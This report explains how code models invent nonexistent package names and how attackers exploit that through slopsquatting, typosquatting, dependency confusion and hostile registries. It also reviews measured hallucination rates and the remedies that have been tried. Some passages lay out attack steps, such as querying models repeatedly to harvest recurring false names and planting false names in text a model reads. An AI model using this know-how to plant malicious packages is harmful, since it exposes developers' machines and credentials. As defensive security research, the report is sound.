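# Hallucinated package names and malicious packages as risks when AI agents install software

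## What happens when software is installed from a public registry?

Programmers seldom write all of a program themselves. They also use packages, which are named, versioned bundles of code that other programs can install and use. Developers publish packages on a registry, a server from which others download them. Python's main public registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index, and JavaScript's is npm. A program called a package manager finds, downloads and installs packages. Most Python users use pip, and JavaScript's package manager is also called npm.

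Language models that write code sometimes name packages that do not exist in the registry, an error known as package hallucination. This is a security risk because anyone can register an unused name. An attacker can register a name that models tend to invent, a practice called slopsquatting, and anyone who follows the model's suggestion then installs the attacker's code. The attacker does not have to break into pip, npm or a registry, because an ordinary install command fetches whatever package is registered under the name it is given.

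### From a name to a set of files

Suppose a developer types `pip install requests` to install a popular library that fetches web pages. The pip documentation divides the installation into four stages: pip reads what the user asked for, works out everything it must install, builds any packages that need building, and copies the results into place.

Pip first checks whether the text after `install` is a web address, a local directory or a local archive file. If it is none of these, pip treats it as a package name, possibly with a version condition, and looks the name up on PyPI. It cannot tell whether this is the name the user meant. *Typosquatting in package managers* (2025) states that "package managers accept whatever name you type", and the same is true if the name came from a tutorial or a language model.

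The installer then chooses a version. pip takes the latest one that satisfies the conditions given, excluding pre-releases, so with no conditions it installs the newest stable release. According to npm, a package name without a version normally fetches the version tagged "latest" in the registry. In both cases, the publisher decides which version people get when they give only a name, and can change it from one day to the next. Many installations leave the version open. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimated that 40 to 50 percent of installations of litellm, a library installed 15 to 20 million times a week, took the newest version.

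The package will usually have dependencies, which are other packages it needs to run, and those have dependencies of their own. The package manager installs the whole chain. In an example from pip's documentation, a package named quux needs foo, which needs bar, which needs baz, so one command installs four packages, starting with baz. Real chains are longer. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that the average npm package implicitly trusts 79 third-party packages. The user typed only the first name and the packages' developers supplied the rest, so one bad name far down the chain is enough to bring in hostile code.

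Finally, the package manager downloads and unpacks the archives. Neither pip nor npm stops at this point to show the user the list of packages and ask for consent.

### Which code runs, and when

Downloaded files do no harm until something executes them. *Killing Two Birds with One Stone* (2023), a study of malicious packages on npm and PyPI, distinguishes three times this can happen: during installation, when a program imports the package, and when the program later calls one of the package's functions.

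For Python, what happens during installation depends on the format of the archive. A wheel is already built, in effect a renamed zip file, and pip only has to unpack it. A source distribution contains raw source, which pip has to build by running code that the package's author wrote. In older packages this code is in a file called `setup.py`. pip's *Secure installs* states that, by default, installing "involves running arbitrary code from distributions". The publisher picks the format, so an attacker who wants code to run during installation can upload a source distribution and no wheel. Veracode's *Python Package Installation Attacks* points out that even if the user chooses a wheel, a single source-only package anywhere among its dependencies brings back the build step. pip may also build a source distribution when the user asks it only to download the package or do a dry run, so *Python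 packaging* advises against using pip to inspect untrusted source packages. The option `--only-binary :all:` tells pip to refuse source distributions, but installation then fails where no wheel exists.

npm long had a more direct route. A package could declare scripts named `preinstall`, `install` and `postinstall`, and npm ran them automatically, with all the rights of the user who had typed the command. They could read that user's files and environment variables and open network connections. The scripts need not even be JavaScript. According to npm's *scripts*, any executable file will do. Honest packages use them for such work as compiling code for the machine at hand, but few need them: *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* cites a figure of 2.2 percent of packages.

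Since version 12 (July 2026), npm no longer runs the install scripts of dependencies unless the project has explicitly allowed them, and it no longer fetches dependencies from Git repositories or arbitrary web addresses without permission. GitHub, which runs npm, describes these defaults in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). If a script has not been approved, npm installs the package, skips the script and prints a warning. Older versions still run install scripts without approval, and nearly all the published research on npm attacks describes that older behaviour.

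Attackers favoured install scripts for their speed. As GitHub explains, they could steal credentials at once and use them to spread further, without waiting for anybody to use the package. Blocking the scripts often only delays the attack, because people install packages to import them, and an import executes the package's opening file (`__init__.py` in Python or `index.js` in JavaScript). Edge (2016) made this objection in *Typosquatting in package repositories*, a decade before npm changed its default, arguing that the user's own program will eventually import the wrong name and run the attacker's code.

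An installed Python package can also run code before any program imports it. When Python starts, it reads files ending in `.pth` from the directory where packages live and executes any line in them that begins with `import`. According to Python's *site*, these lines run at every start, whether or not any program is going to use the package. Python 3.15 is moving this function to a new kind of file, ending in `.start`, but code in those files also runs at every start. A wheel can carry such a file, so refusing source distributions does not prevent this. In March 2026, litellm had two malicious releases. According to *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026), version 1.82.7 had its credential stealer in an ordinary module, which ran only if the victim imported the package. Version 1.82.8 had it in a `.pth` file, so after installation it would run without an import when the next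 Python process started in that environment, and that process could be pip itself.

### Who may register a name

PyPI and npm exist so that anyone can share code. Publishing on them takes an account and an upload, and Edge says there is "little or no" vetting. PyPI receives about 700 to 800 new projects a day, by its own count, too many for a person to read each one before release. In *Defending Against Package Typosquatting*, Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues (2020) identify the size of the registries and the ease of publishing as the two conditions that let attacks on package names flourish.

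All names on PyPI share one flat list, with no prefix to show who published a package. Langa (2017) calls a unique name "a finite resource" in *PEP 541*, the proposal on which PyPI's current rules are based. The rules give a name to whoever claims it first. PyPI's *Name Retention* covers the case of a developer who runs a project outside PyPI and finds that a stranger has registered its name there. The stranger keeps the name, even if the outside project is well known and the one on PyPI is not. PyPI's maintainers will not reassign a name against the wishes of an owner they can reach.

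Public registries place some limits on what people can publish. PyPI removes malware, but only after somebody has noticed it. It also blocks certain names in advance for security reasons and removes packages that are empty or do nothing, which it treats as squatting. This rule catches people who hoard names but is unlikely to catch someone who puts a small working function behind one. npm has similar rules against squatting. It also offers scopes, which are names of the form `@organisation/package` under which only the scope's holder can publish. Scopes do not restrict who can publish packages outside them.

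When a user tries to install a package whose name nobody has registered, pip reports that it found no matching distribution, and npm reports a "404 Not Found" error. Both stop without installing anything or running third-party code. This error is the main built-in protection against invented names, and it lasts only until somebody registers the name. After that, the same command prints the usual progress lines and reports success.

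### Two older attacks on names

Attackers were exploiting package names well before language models wrote code. Typosquatting means registering a name close to that of a real package to catch people who mistype or misread it. Nikolai Tschacher measured how well this works in a 2016 bachelor's thesis at the University of Hamburg. Tschacher uploaded about 200 packages to PyPI, npm and RubyGems (Ruby's registry) under names such as `reqeusts` for `requests`. An algorithm for producing likely typos generated 166 of the names, according to Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code*. Each package contained a harmless program that reported back to Tschacher's server during installation and warned the user of the mistake.

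Over roughly two months, the server received 45,334 requests from 17,289 distinct internet addresses, according to Tschacher's own account, quoted in *Typosquatting Package Managers* (2016). PyPI accounted for most of the addresses, 15,221 by Edge's count, compared with 1,631 for RubyGems and 525 for npm. An address doesn't always correspond to one person or machine, and about a tenth of those Tschacher could trace belonged to Amazon's cloud, so some of the traffic may have come from automated systems. Still, 43 percent of the installations ran with administrator rights, which would have given a real attacker control of the whole machine.

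The experiment's program also searched users' command histories for other names they had tried to install in error. Many were reasonable guesses rather than typos. People had asked for `scikit` when the package is called `scikit-learn`, or for `git` and `docker`, which are tools and not Python packages. Tschacher registered some of the names found this way for the second phase, with good success. A model that invents a plausible package name makes much the same kind of mistake.

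Dependency confusion can occur even when the package name is correct. Many companies keep internal packages on a private registry and set up their package manager to search both that registry and the public one. In 2021, security researcher Alex Birsan showed that an outsider can exploit this setup by publishing a public package under the name of an internal one. pip, for example, gives no registry priority and installs the highest version it finds. If the company's package is at version 1.4 and the outsider's is at 99.0, pip installs the outsider's. Birsan collected internal names from leaked configuration files and other public sources, registered them, and got code to run inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft. According to *Dependency Confusion* (2021), the companies paid over $130,000 in rewards for the reports. pip's documentation now warns that `--extra-index-url`,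 the option that adds a second registry, is unsafe for private packages.

### Pointing the package manager elsewhere

An attacker can also leave the package name unchanged and make the installer use a different registry. pip's `--index-url` option replaces PyPI with any server the user chooses, and a configuration file can do the same without appearing in the command. Companies rely on this for their private registries. But projects can also include configuration files, so someone who downloads a stranger's code and follows its setup instructions may be installing packages from a server the stranger chose.

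*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) describes a series of tests that used purpose-built untrusted registries. One served a doctored version of `express`, a very common JavaScript package, under the number 4.18.99, with a script that sent data out during installation. The package name was spelled correctly, so checking the spelling would not have helped. Based on a search of public code on GitHub, the study estimates that one to a few thousand projects per programming language add an untrusted registry, and the projects' instructions often do not mention it. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and an untrusted registry is not necessarily hostile.

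A hostile registry can occasionally do more than a hostile package. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-13346* describes a flaw that let a hostile registry make pip write files anywhere on the disk, even when installing wheels. Pip 26.2 fixed it, according to pip's *Announcement*. The flaw mattered mainly to people who already refused source distributions, because a hostile registry can run code on anyone else's machine by serving a source distribution.

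### When an agent types the command

Coding agents increasingly run the install command. A coding agent is a language model that runs commands and edits files in a loop to finish a software task, and a run is one attempt by an agent at one task, in training or in a test. If a program fails because a library is missing, the agent can pick a package name, install the package and continue within seconds, and the package's code may run before any person has read the name. Developers often confine an agent to a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what the code run inside it can reach. But a sandbox with an open connection to PyPI or npm still lets in strangers' code, and everything above about names, versions and scripts applies inside it.

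This report uses four terms to describe protective measures. A mirror is an internal server that supplies packages in place of the public registry. An allowlist names the only packages that a user or agent may install. A lockfile records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every package to install. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes.

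## How often do code models name packages that do not exist?

Every model in the studies below names some packages that do not exist, but the rates differ more than tenfold. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested five models that AI companies were offering in April 2026 and found that 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the package names in their answers were invented. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, measured rates of 16 to 48 percent for eight small open models, which anyone can download and run on modest hardware. Differences between the models explain part of this gap, but the studies also collect names in different ways, check them against different lists and divide by different totals, and choices like these can nearly double a rate.

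### How researchers count an invented name

To measure how often models name packages that do not exist, researchers give a model a set of programming tasks, extract the package names from its answers, and look up each name in a list of every package in the registry on a certain date. A name missing from the list counts as a hallucination.

Checking whether a package exists is easy to automate, but extracting package names from a model's output is harder. Install commands are the cleanest source because they name packages directly, but models seldom write them unasked. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), the study that most later ones build on, found them in only 7 percent of outputs. The researchers therefore also asked the models for names in two ways. They showed each model the code it had just written and asked which packages the code needed, as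 a user might after an error message. Separately, they gave it the original task again and asked which packages would help. Their instructions told the model to begin its answer with a package name, so it had no proper way to reply that the task needed none. This may have led the models to invent some names that would never have appeared in the code.

Churilov took package names only from install commands and the code's import statements. Djire and colleagues, in their main experiment, asked only for a list of useful packages, without any code. Rates from different designs are not directly comparable, even for the same model.

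### Where the count goes wrong

A Python package can have a different name from the module that programs import from it. For example, developers install the image library OpenCV with `pip install opencv-python` but import it with `import cv2`. A researcher who takes `cv2` from the import line and searches for a package of that name may wrongly count it as invented. Raj and Sahu (2026) built a detector for invented names and report in *Names Can Hurt* that mismatches like this one, or `PIL` for the package Pillow, caused most of its mistakes.

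Spracklen and colleagues did not use import statements because an import name can differ from its package's name. Churilov did use them, and the first three versions of that study counted correct imports as invented packages. The fourth version, from November 2026, removes those imports using a table of about 1,157 known import names. This and several smaller corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count of invented names fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 names removed were correct imports. Rarer mismatches missing from the table still inflate the count slightly.

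Churilov kept a name in the count if it appeared in even one install command, because `pip install cv2` could download a stranger's package, while `import cv2` only loads a module that is already on the machine.

Modules from a language's standard library cause a similar error. Python comes with `os`, `math` and `json`, so PyPI does not list them. Across eight models at default settings, Djire and colleagues found a Python rate of 32.3 percent when they counted standard modules as inventions and 24.7 percent when they did not. When the models had to review and revise their own answers, the gap between the two rates was 9.4 percentage points. Churilov looked for the same error and found no standard-library names among the candidates, so the size of the error depends on how a study collects names. Spracklen and colleagues compared their names with the registry lists alone, so their Python figures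 may include some of these modules.

Faulty extraction software can distort the measured rate more than either of these. Raj and Sahu's first version searched the whole answer for anything that looked like an import, so it picked up "github" and "python" from ordinary English sentences and `np` from the line `import numpy as np`. It flagged at least one name in the final answer for 79 percent of the prompts. The figure fell to 57 percent with a better extractor, and to 30 percent after they added a table of 24 import names. All three measurements used the same small model (Llama 3.1 8B), but their sets of prompts only partly overlapped, so the repairs don't account for all of the drop.

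The registry list also causes errors, because an invented name counts as valid if somebody has since registered it. If an attacker registered the name before the researcher checked it, the most dangerous suggestions are left out of the count. Spracklen and colleagues therefore call their rates a lower bound, although the standard-library error raises the rates.

Raj and Sahu tried to catch registered names with a second check, which relies mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to a GitHub page. Their system raised 179 flags in all, about half of them for names that already existed on PyPI. These included `pil`, `faiss` and `tabula`, which resemble the names of well-known projects. Such a flag is weak evidence of malice, since the system also flagged `taskgraph`, which they identify as a Mozilla project.

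An outdated list causes the opposite error, because a package published after the list's date looks invented. In early versions, Churilov checked answers from April 2026 against lists from 2025. For the corrected version, Churilov queried the live registries in two rounds on consecutive days in November 2026 and compared each package's creation date with the time the model had named it. The comparison showed that 161 supposedly invented packages had existed when they were named.

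Of 2,282 distinct names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 (1.1 percent) had been registered about six months later, and at least one of these packages contained malware. New registrations over a few months therefore distort the count of nonexistent names only slightly. Older registrations may matter more. Thirteen of the npm names in the models' answers were placeholders that npm had put in place of malicious packages. A simple lookup counts these as existing packages, although they are useless to someone who needs working software. Across npm and PyPI, Churilov found at least 23 names that had once carried malware and that models still suggested.

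### Older models: 19.7 percent of names invented

In a study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models, all released by early 2024. Three were commercial models from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo), and the other 13 were open models, including versions of CodeLlama, DeepSeek Coder and Mistral. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. For the other half, a language model turned descriptions of popular packages into coding tasks. Each of the 16 models answered 19,200 prompts about Python, and 14 of them also answered 19,200 about JavaScript, for a total of 30 tests and 576,000 code samples.

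The models gave 2.23 million package names, counting repeats. Of these, 440,445 (19.7 percent) were missing from the lists of PyPI and npm packages that the researchers collected on 10 January 2024. The missing names included 205,474 distinct names.

The 19.7 percent rate combines all 30 tests and mostly reflects open models, which took 24 of them. The average rate was 21.7 percent for open models and 5.2 percent for commercial ones. Rates in individual tests ranged from 3.59 percent, for GPT-4 Turbo in Python, to 35.71 percent, for CodeLlama 7B in JavaScript. The 3.59 percent figure covers only Python, though later work often cites it as the best rate of any model in the study. GPT-4 Turbo's rate was 4.00 percent in JavaScript and about 3.8 percent across both languages. Most models did worse in JavaScript, where the average rate was 21.3 percent, compared with 15.8 percent in Python.

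The names inside install commands matter most to a user who copies commands from an answer, but there are far fewer of them. GPT-4 Turbo invented 52 of the 1,381 names it gave in `pip install` commands (3.8 percent) and 83 of the 930 it gave in `npm install` commands (8.9 percent).

The measured rate depends heavily on the choice of prompts and method. In an earlier test, the security researcher Bar Lanyado found rates of 24.2 percent for GPT-3.5 and 22.2 percent for GPT-4. Spracklen and colleagues, who cite that test for comparison, found Python rates of 5.76 and 4.05 percent for the same two models.

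### Do the same false names come back?

An attacker has to register a name before a victim tries to install it, so a name that a model invents only once is of little use. To see how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same false name came back all ten times in 43 percent of cases and never came back in 39 percent. Overall, 58 percent of the names recurred more than once.

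An attacker can therefore find names that a model is likely to repeat by asking the same question several times and noting which ones recur. But the 43 percent applies only to prompts that had already produced a hallucinated name once, and the test covered four models and only Python. The wording of each prompt also stayed the same, whereas real users phrase the same need in many different ways. In the main experiment, the open models listed their packages at a temperature of 0.01, which leaves almost no randomness in the output. If the repeat test used the same setting, that alone would explain some of the repetition.

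A model could invent the same name repeatedly, but different models usually invented different names. Of the distinct invented names, 81 percent appeared in the output of only one model each, even though the study included several models from the same families. An attacker in 2024 would therefore have had to choose which model's users to target.

### The frontier models of 2026

Churilov reran Spracklen and colleagues' prompts on five newer models between 22 and 28 April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. For each model, the table gives the share of all package names that were invented and the share of all answers that contained at least one invented name.

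| Model | Invented share of package names | Answers with an invented name | Answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of false packages when measured per name, but the lowest when measured per answer. It declined or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain a false package. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, so the result may not hold in normal use.

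Measured per name, these models have about the same hallucination rate as the commercial models of 2024, which averaged 5.2 percent. DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weights model (one whose developer has published it for download), no longer stands apart from the closed models. All five had higher rates for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The comparison over time is loose, though. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models for them, while Churilov took them from the code and removed several kinds of false alarm. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would lower their rates.

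These are the best available figures for the frontier models of 2026, but they represent those models only roughly. Two of the five models tested are smaller and cheaper, neither Claude model used extended thinking, and none of the five could search the web or query a registry. The identity of one is also uncertain, because DeepSeek's service returned the name of a different model for part of the run. No comparable measurement exists for the strongest models released later in the year.

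The low percentages still leave attackers many names to choose from. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the lowest rate per name, invented 605 distinct names. All five models invented 104 of the same names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registers one of these shared names can reach users of several companies' models. Of the 104, 54 are one character away from the name of a real package.

An attacker could not register all of the 104 names. Four of the npm names are in a scope that an organisation already owns. Socket, a company that monitors package security, judged that an outsider could register the other 12. PyPI's security team reviewed an earlier, longer list and found that outsiders could register 41 of its names. Collecting all the answers cost about $1,160 in model fees, which an attacker could easily afford.

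### Small open models, and why one model can have two rates

Djire and colleagues tested eight open models with one to eight billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, commonly used to measure its size). They wrote 1,000 prompts for each of four languages (Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust) from descriptions of popular packages, and ran the experiment three times. They checked the package names the models produced against the contents of each registry on 4 March 2026 and the standard libraries.

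Across the four languages, Mistral 7B had the lowest rate, 16.1 percent, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the highest, 47.9 percent. Rates for one model in one language ranged from 7.6 percent, for Mistral 7B in JavaScript, to 63.1 percent, for Qwen 2.5 1.5B in Rust. In the DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families, the larger model's rate was 18 to 20 percentage points below the smaller one's. People run models like these on their own hardware, so the low rates of frontier models do not describe everyone's risk.

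The study also shows how one set of answers can yield two very different rates. The smallest DeepSeek model, with 1.3 billion parameters, gave 3,024 package names in response to the Python prompts, and 1,077 of them did not exist. The pooled rate is

1,077 / 3,024 = 0.356, or 35.6 percent.

For the same model and answers, Djire and colleagues calculated the share of invented package names for each prompt. The mean of those shares is 20.7 percent.

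Pooling weights every package name equally, so prompts that produce longer lists count for more. Averaging the rates for each prompt counts all prompts equally, including those for which the model named no packages, which count as zero. The pooled rate is higher when longer lists contain a larger share of invented names, as they usually did here, and when many answers name no packages.

A made-up example shows how the rate depends on the averaging method and on whether empty answers count. Suppose a model names ten packages for the first prompt, six of which do not exist, then two real packages for the second and none for the third. Pooling all the names gives a rate of 6 out of 12, or 50 percent. Averaging the rates for each prompt (60, 0 and 0 percent) gives 20 percent, or 30 percent if the empty answer is left out.

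Both calculations are valid, but they measure different things. The pooled rate is the chance that a name picked at random from the model's output is false, which is useful to an attacker collecting names. The average describes a typical prompt. Churilov separately reports a third measure, the chance that an answer contains at least one false name, which matters to a user who installs everything in the answer. Changing the calculation could reduce a headline figure such as "36 percent of packages are hallucinated" to 21 percent, even if the model stayed the same.

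### Rust, where many of the errors may not be errors

In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave 2,794 Rust coding tasks to six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus. They extracted 48,494 references to crates, as Rust packages are called, from the code and could not match 10,779 of them (22.23 percent) to any known crate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rate of unmatched references, 16.18 percent, and Claude 4 Opus the highest, 26.90 percent. Open models had slightly lower rates on average than commercial ones, and larger versions of the same model did not consistently have lower rates than smaller ones.

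Measurement error probably explains much of why strong commercial models look several times less reliable in Rust than in Python in these figures. Zheng and colleagues found that 45.47 percent of the supposedly invented names belonged to real modules, mostly from Rust's standard library, that their method had mistaken for crates. If that share holds for all six models, only about 12 percent of the references were names that this error does not explain.

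The study counts module names such as `thread` as mistakes by the models, which may be too harsh. Rust code often imports `std::thread` and then calls `thread::spawn`. That is correct Rust, but it has the same form as `tokio::spawn`, which the study's extraction rules read as a reference to the crate tokio. "Thread" was the most frequent invented name in the study, with 1,086 appearances. Five others in the top ten are ordinary Rust names with a stray "t" in front, such as `tu32` and `thashset`. This looks more like a fault in the extraction software than something a model would write repeatedly.

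A false package name also leads less directly to an attack in Rust. Rust's package manager, Cargo, downloads a crate only if the project's `Cargo.toml` file lists it, so a false name in the source code installs nothing unless a person or an agent also adds it to that file. Zheng and colleagues point this out and describe their rate as a sign of confusion about dependencies rather than a measure of installations.

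### When the prompt supplies the false name

The measurements so far cover natural hallucination, in which the prompt describes a task and the model invents false names on its own. Slopsquatting exploits this kind of hallucination. Tests of induced hallucination put a false name in the prompt and check whether the model notices, and hallucination rates in these tests are far higher.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters, on 270 impossible programming requests. Some required a package that does not exist, and others broke a mathematical law. In one request, a user with a deadline needed the npm package `dotenv-vault-lite` to load settings from a file. The package does not exist, but 16 of the 17 models complied. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.2, supplied an install command, sample code, a list of options and a tip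 about keeping the settings file private.

Churilov's test also included DeepSeek V3.2, and 4.8 percent of the package names it gave did not exist. Dasu and colleagues gave the model 22 requests that named a false npm package or Rust crate, and it accepted the false name in all 22. These results do not conflict, because Churilov measured the share of false names in ordinary work, while Dasu and colleagues used prompts designed to mislead the model. Quoting the second result as the rate at which the model hallucinates packages would exaggerate the problem about twentyfold.

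Dasu and colleagues found that, overall, 17 models accepted false npm packages on 94 percent of prompts, false Rust crates on 87 percent and false Python modules on 63 percent. The models accepted misspelled names of real packages on only 14 percent, since they usually corrected the spelling. A plausible false name is thus much harder for a model to reject than a typo. The categories are small, with 12 prompts for npm packages and 10 for Rust crates, and each model answered each prompt once. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 94 percent of a sample of 138.

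Model size helped less here than with impossible mathematics. The four smallest models accepted every false npm package and Rust crate, and the five largest still accepted 85 percent. The exception was MiniMax-M3, which accepted half, but it reasoned for so long that it ran out of room before answering 28 of its 361 prompts. It also attributed the nonexistent package `@secure-io/sanitize` to Microsoft, which gives a reader less reason to check that the package exists. Across 1,547 answers to similar requests that could be fulfilled, the models wrongly refused only once.

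In other tests, too, a false name in the prompt sharply raised the rate. Djire and colleagues told the small models they tested to install and use packages that did not exist. The rate for Mistral 7B, the best of the eight on ordinary prompts, rose from 8–25 percent, depending on the language, to 47–77 percent. Raj and Sahu saw a similar rise with Llama 3.1 8B. After one retry, their system still flagged a name on 73 percent of the prompts in the worst category of bait, compared with none of the data-engineering prompts. Some of the flagged packages do exist, so these two figures are not strictly hallucination rates.

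An induced error needs someone to supply the name first, such as a colleague who misremembers it or an attacker who plants it in a text the model will read. The wording of the request then affects whether the model objects. Across all the impossible requests in Dasu and colleagues' tests, not only those about packages, models went along with 64 percent of those worded as a job for internal documentation and 43 percent of those worded as a question from someone learning the language. Each request appeared in only one wording, so some of this difference may come from the requests themselves.

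## Why do models invent package names, and what reduces it?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, picking each one using probabilities it computes for every token in its vocabulary. This process doesn't include looking up package names in a registry, so the model produces false names the same way it produces real ones. Why a model produces a particular false name is much less clear. Spracklen and colleagues call the underlying causes an open question, and most of the evidence consists of patterns in the names themselves.

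### Names built from plausible parts

Many invented names fit the task so well that they look real. For example, Python programs import Google's data format Protocol Buffers as `google.protobuf`, and a model asked how to install it may suggest `google-protobuf`, which is not on PyPI. The real package is `protobuf`. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this error to misleading associations in the training data.

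Most of the invented Python names that Spracklen and colleagues studied were not misspellings of real ones. They counted how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn each of 76,489 invented names into the nearest real name. One or two changes were enough for 13.4 percent of the names, while 37.9 percent needed three to five and 48.6 percent needed six or more. An attacker would therefore have to query a model to find most of these names, rather than guess them by altering popular names as typosquatters do. The names that all five models Churilov tested invented may be easier to guess, since about half are one character away from a real one.

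Zheng and colleagues report the opposite pattern for Rust, where 86 percent of the false references (excluding misread module names) were within five characters of a real crate. About a third lacked a hyphen found in the real name, such as `httpresponse` for `http-response`. They conclude that the models produce slight variations on real names. But three of their examples match `HttpResponse`, `TokenTree` and `ServiceBuilder`, which are ordinary type names in correct Rust code, so some of this pattern probably comes from the extraction fault described above.

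### Real names from another language

Models sometimes give a package name that exists only in another programming language's registry. Spracklen and colleagues compared the invented Python names with the registries of nine other languages and found 6,705 of them (8.7 percent) on npm. The other eight registries together accounted for less than 1 percent. Some of the npm matches may be coincidences, because npm held 5.1 million packages at the time, compared with 573,000 on PyPI.

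Zheng and colleagues give a much higher figure for Rust, 38.9 percent, but they counted differently. They looked only at false names that appeared more than ten times, and they included names from other languages and from operating systems, such as `winuser` from Windows.

Spracklen and colleagues also found that almost none of the invented names belonged to packages that had existed when the models were trained and had since disappeared, though they had expected many. The models named only 133 of the 12,871 packages removed from PyPI, and those 133 made up 0.17 percent of the invented names.

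### Rare and recent libraries

Models invent package names more often on topics that their training data covers thinly. Spracklen and colleagues split their Python prompts into those about questions and packages popular in 2023 and those about older ones. All 16 models had a higher rate of invented names on the recent prompts, by 10 percent on average.

A library's rarity seems to matter even more. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) tested six models on 189 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems that use well-known libraries. None of the 1,134 answers imported a package missing from PyPI, once the researchers had accounted for packages whose import name differs from their package name. The same models then answered 100 prompts that asked for a niche or invented library by name, and 244 of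 the 600 answers contained a false import. The second result is induced hallucination, because the prompts supplied many of the names.

Both this test and Churilov's included Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in Churilov's, 4.1 percent of the package names it gave were invented. The prompts probably explain much of the difference, since many of Churilov's asked about packages far less familiar than the libraries in BigCodeBench. Invented names may therefore appear regularly in specialised work even if developers who use only popular libraries rarely see them.

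### Randomness

When a setting called temperature is 0, a model always picks the most probable token, and higher values make it pick less likely tokens more often. For the two OpenAI models that Spracklen and colleagues tested, the hallucination rate rose only slightly between 0 and 1 and then sharply between 1 and 2, reaching 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5. The open models allowed temperatures up to 5, and at the top of that range they named more false packages than real ones.

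Few people use such high temperatures, since most models run at 0.7 to 1 by default. Within the normal range, randomness explains little. Spracklen and colleagues also tried settings that exclude unlikely tokens altogether, and the hallucination rate rose by 1.16 percent on average. A false name is therefore often the model's most probable answer, which fits the finding that many false names recur every time the same prompt is run. In Rust, temperature made no measurable difference. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B stayed between 20.7 and 21.1 percent from temperature 0 to 5. This is what one would expect if many of the counted errors are correct code that the extraction software misread.

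### Five remedies tried on one model

Researchers have tried to prevent invented package names by changing the prompt, the model or how the model chooses tokens. The table shows results for DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, a small open model from 2023 that several studies used.

| Method | False share of names before | False share after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of real names | 16.1% | 12.2% | 25% more time |
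| Self-checking | 16.1% | 13.0% | 94% more time |
| Fine-tuning | 16.1% | 2.7% | 26 points fewer on a coding test |
| Model editing | 44.1% | 17.1% | 1.4 points fewer on the coding test |
| Only listed names allowed | 16.1% | 0% | 13% more time |

The coding score is the percentage of HumanEval's 164 short programming problems that the model solved. The times come from a separate set of prompts. Model editing starts from a higher rate because its developers tested it only on prompts that had produced a false name in at least three of five answers.

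### Retrieval and self-checking

Retrieval puts real package names into the prompt before the model answers. Spracklen and colleagues took the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages and had a language model write questions that each one could help with. This gave them 65,000 statements of the form "Package [x] could answer questions about [y]". For every new prompt, their system found the five statements closest to it in meaning and added them to it. CodeLlama 7B's hallucination rate fell from 26.3 to 13.4 percent, a much larger drop than DeepSeek's.

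The model can still write package names from memory instead of using the added ones. A list of popular packages also leaves out the rare libraries on which models make the most errors, but it is unlikely to include a newly registered malicious package. When Zheng and colleagues drew on the 10,000 most downloaded Rust crates, two models improved by only 1 to 2 percentage points, and a third got slightly worse.

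Self-checking uses the model's own knowledge to catch invented package names. After the model has named its packages, the system asks it whether each one is valid. If the model rejects a name, it must answer again without that name, up to five times in the version that Spracklen and colleagues built. The idea came from an earlier test in which they asked four models "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" Three of the four recognised their own false names more than 75 percent of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, called nearly everything valid, so self-checking lowered its rate of invented names only from 26.3 to 25.5 percent.

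### Comparing the methods on equal terms

Using the same eight small models, four languages and prompts, Djire and colleagues compared retrieval and self-checking with methods that change how the model picks tokens. One of these methods, greedy decoding, sets the temperature to 0. Another, nudging, has a second model supply the next token whenever the first model's confidence falls below a threshold. The table shows the share of package names that were false, averaged over the eight models.

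| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings (temperature 1) | 22.2% | 23.4% | 35.1% | 38.2% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 19.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% | 34.7% | 25.6% |
| Self-checking | 19.0% | 18.1% | 31.9% | 33.4% | 25.6% |
| Nudging | 18.9% | 18.5% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 26.5% |
| Retrieval | 11.5% | 36.1% | 11.7% | 13.3% | 18.1% |

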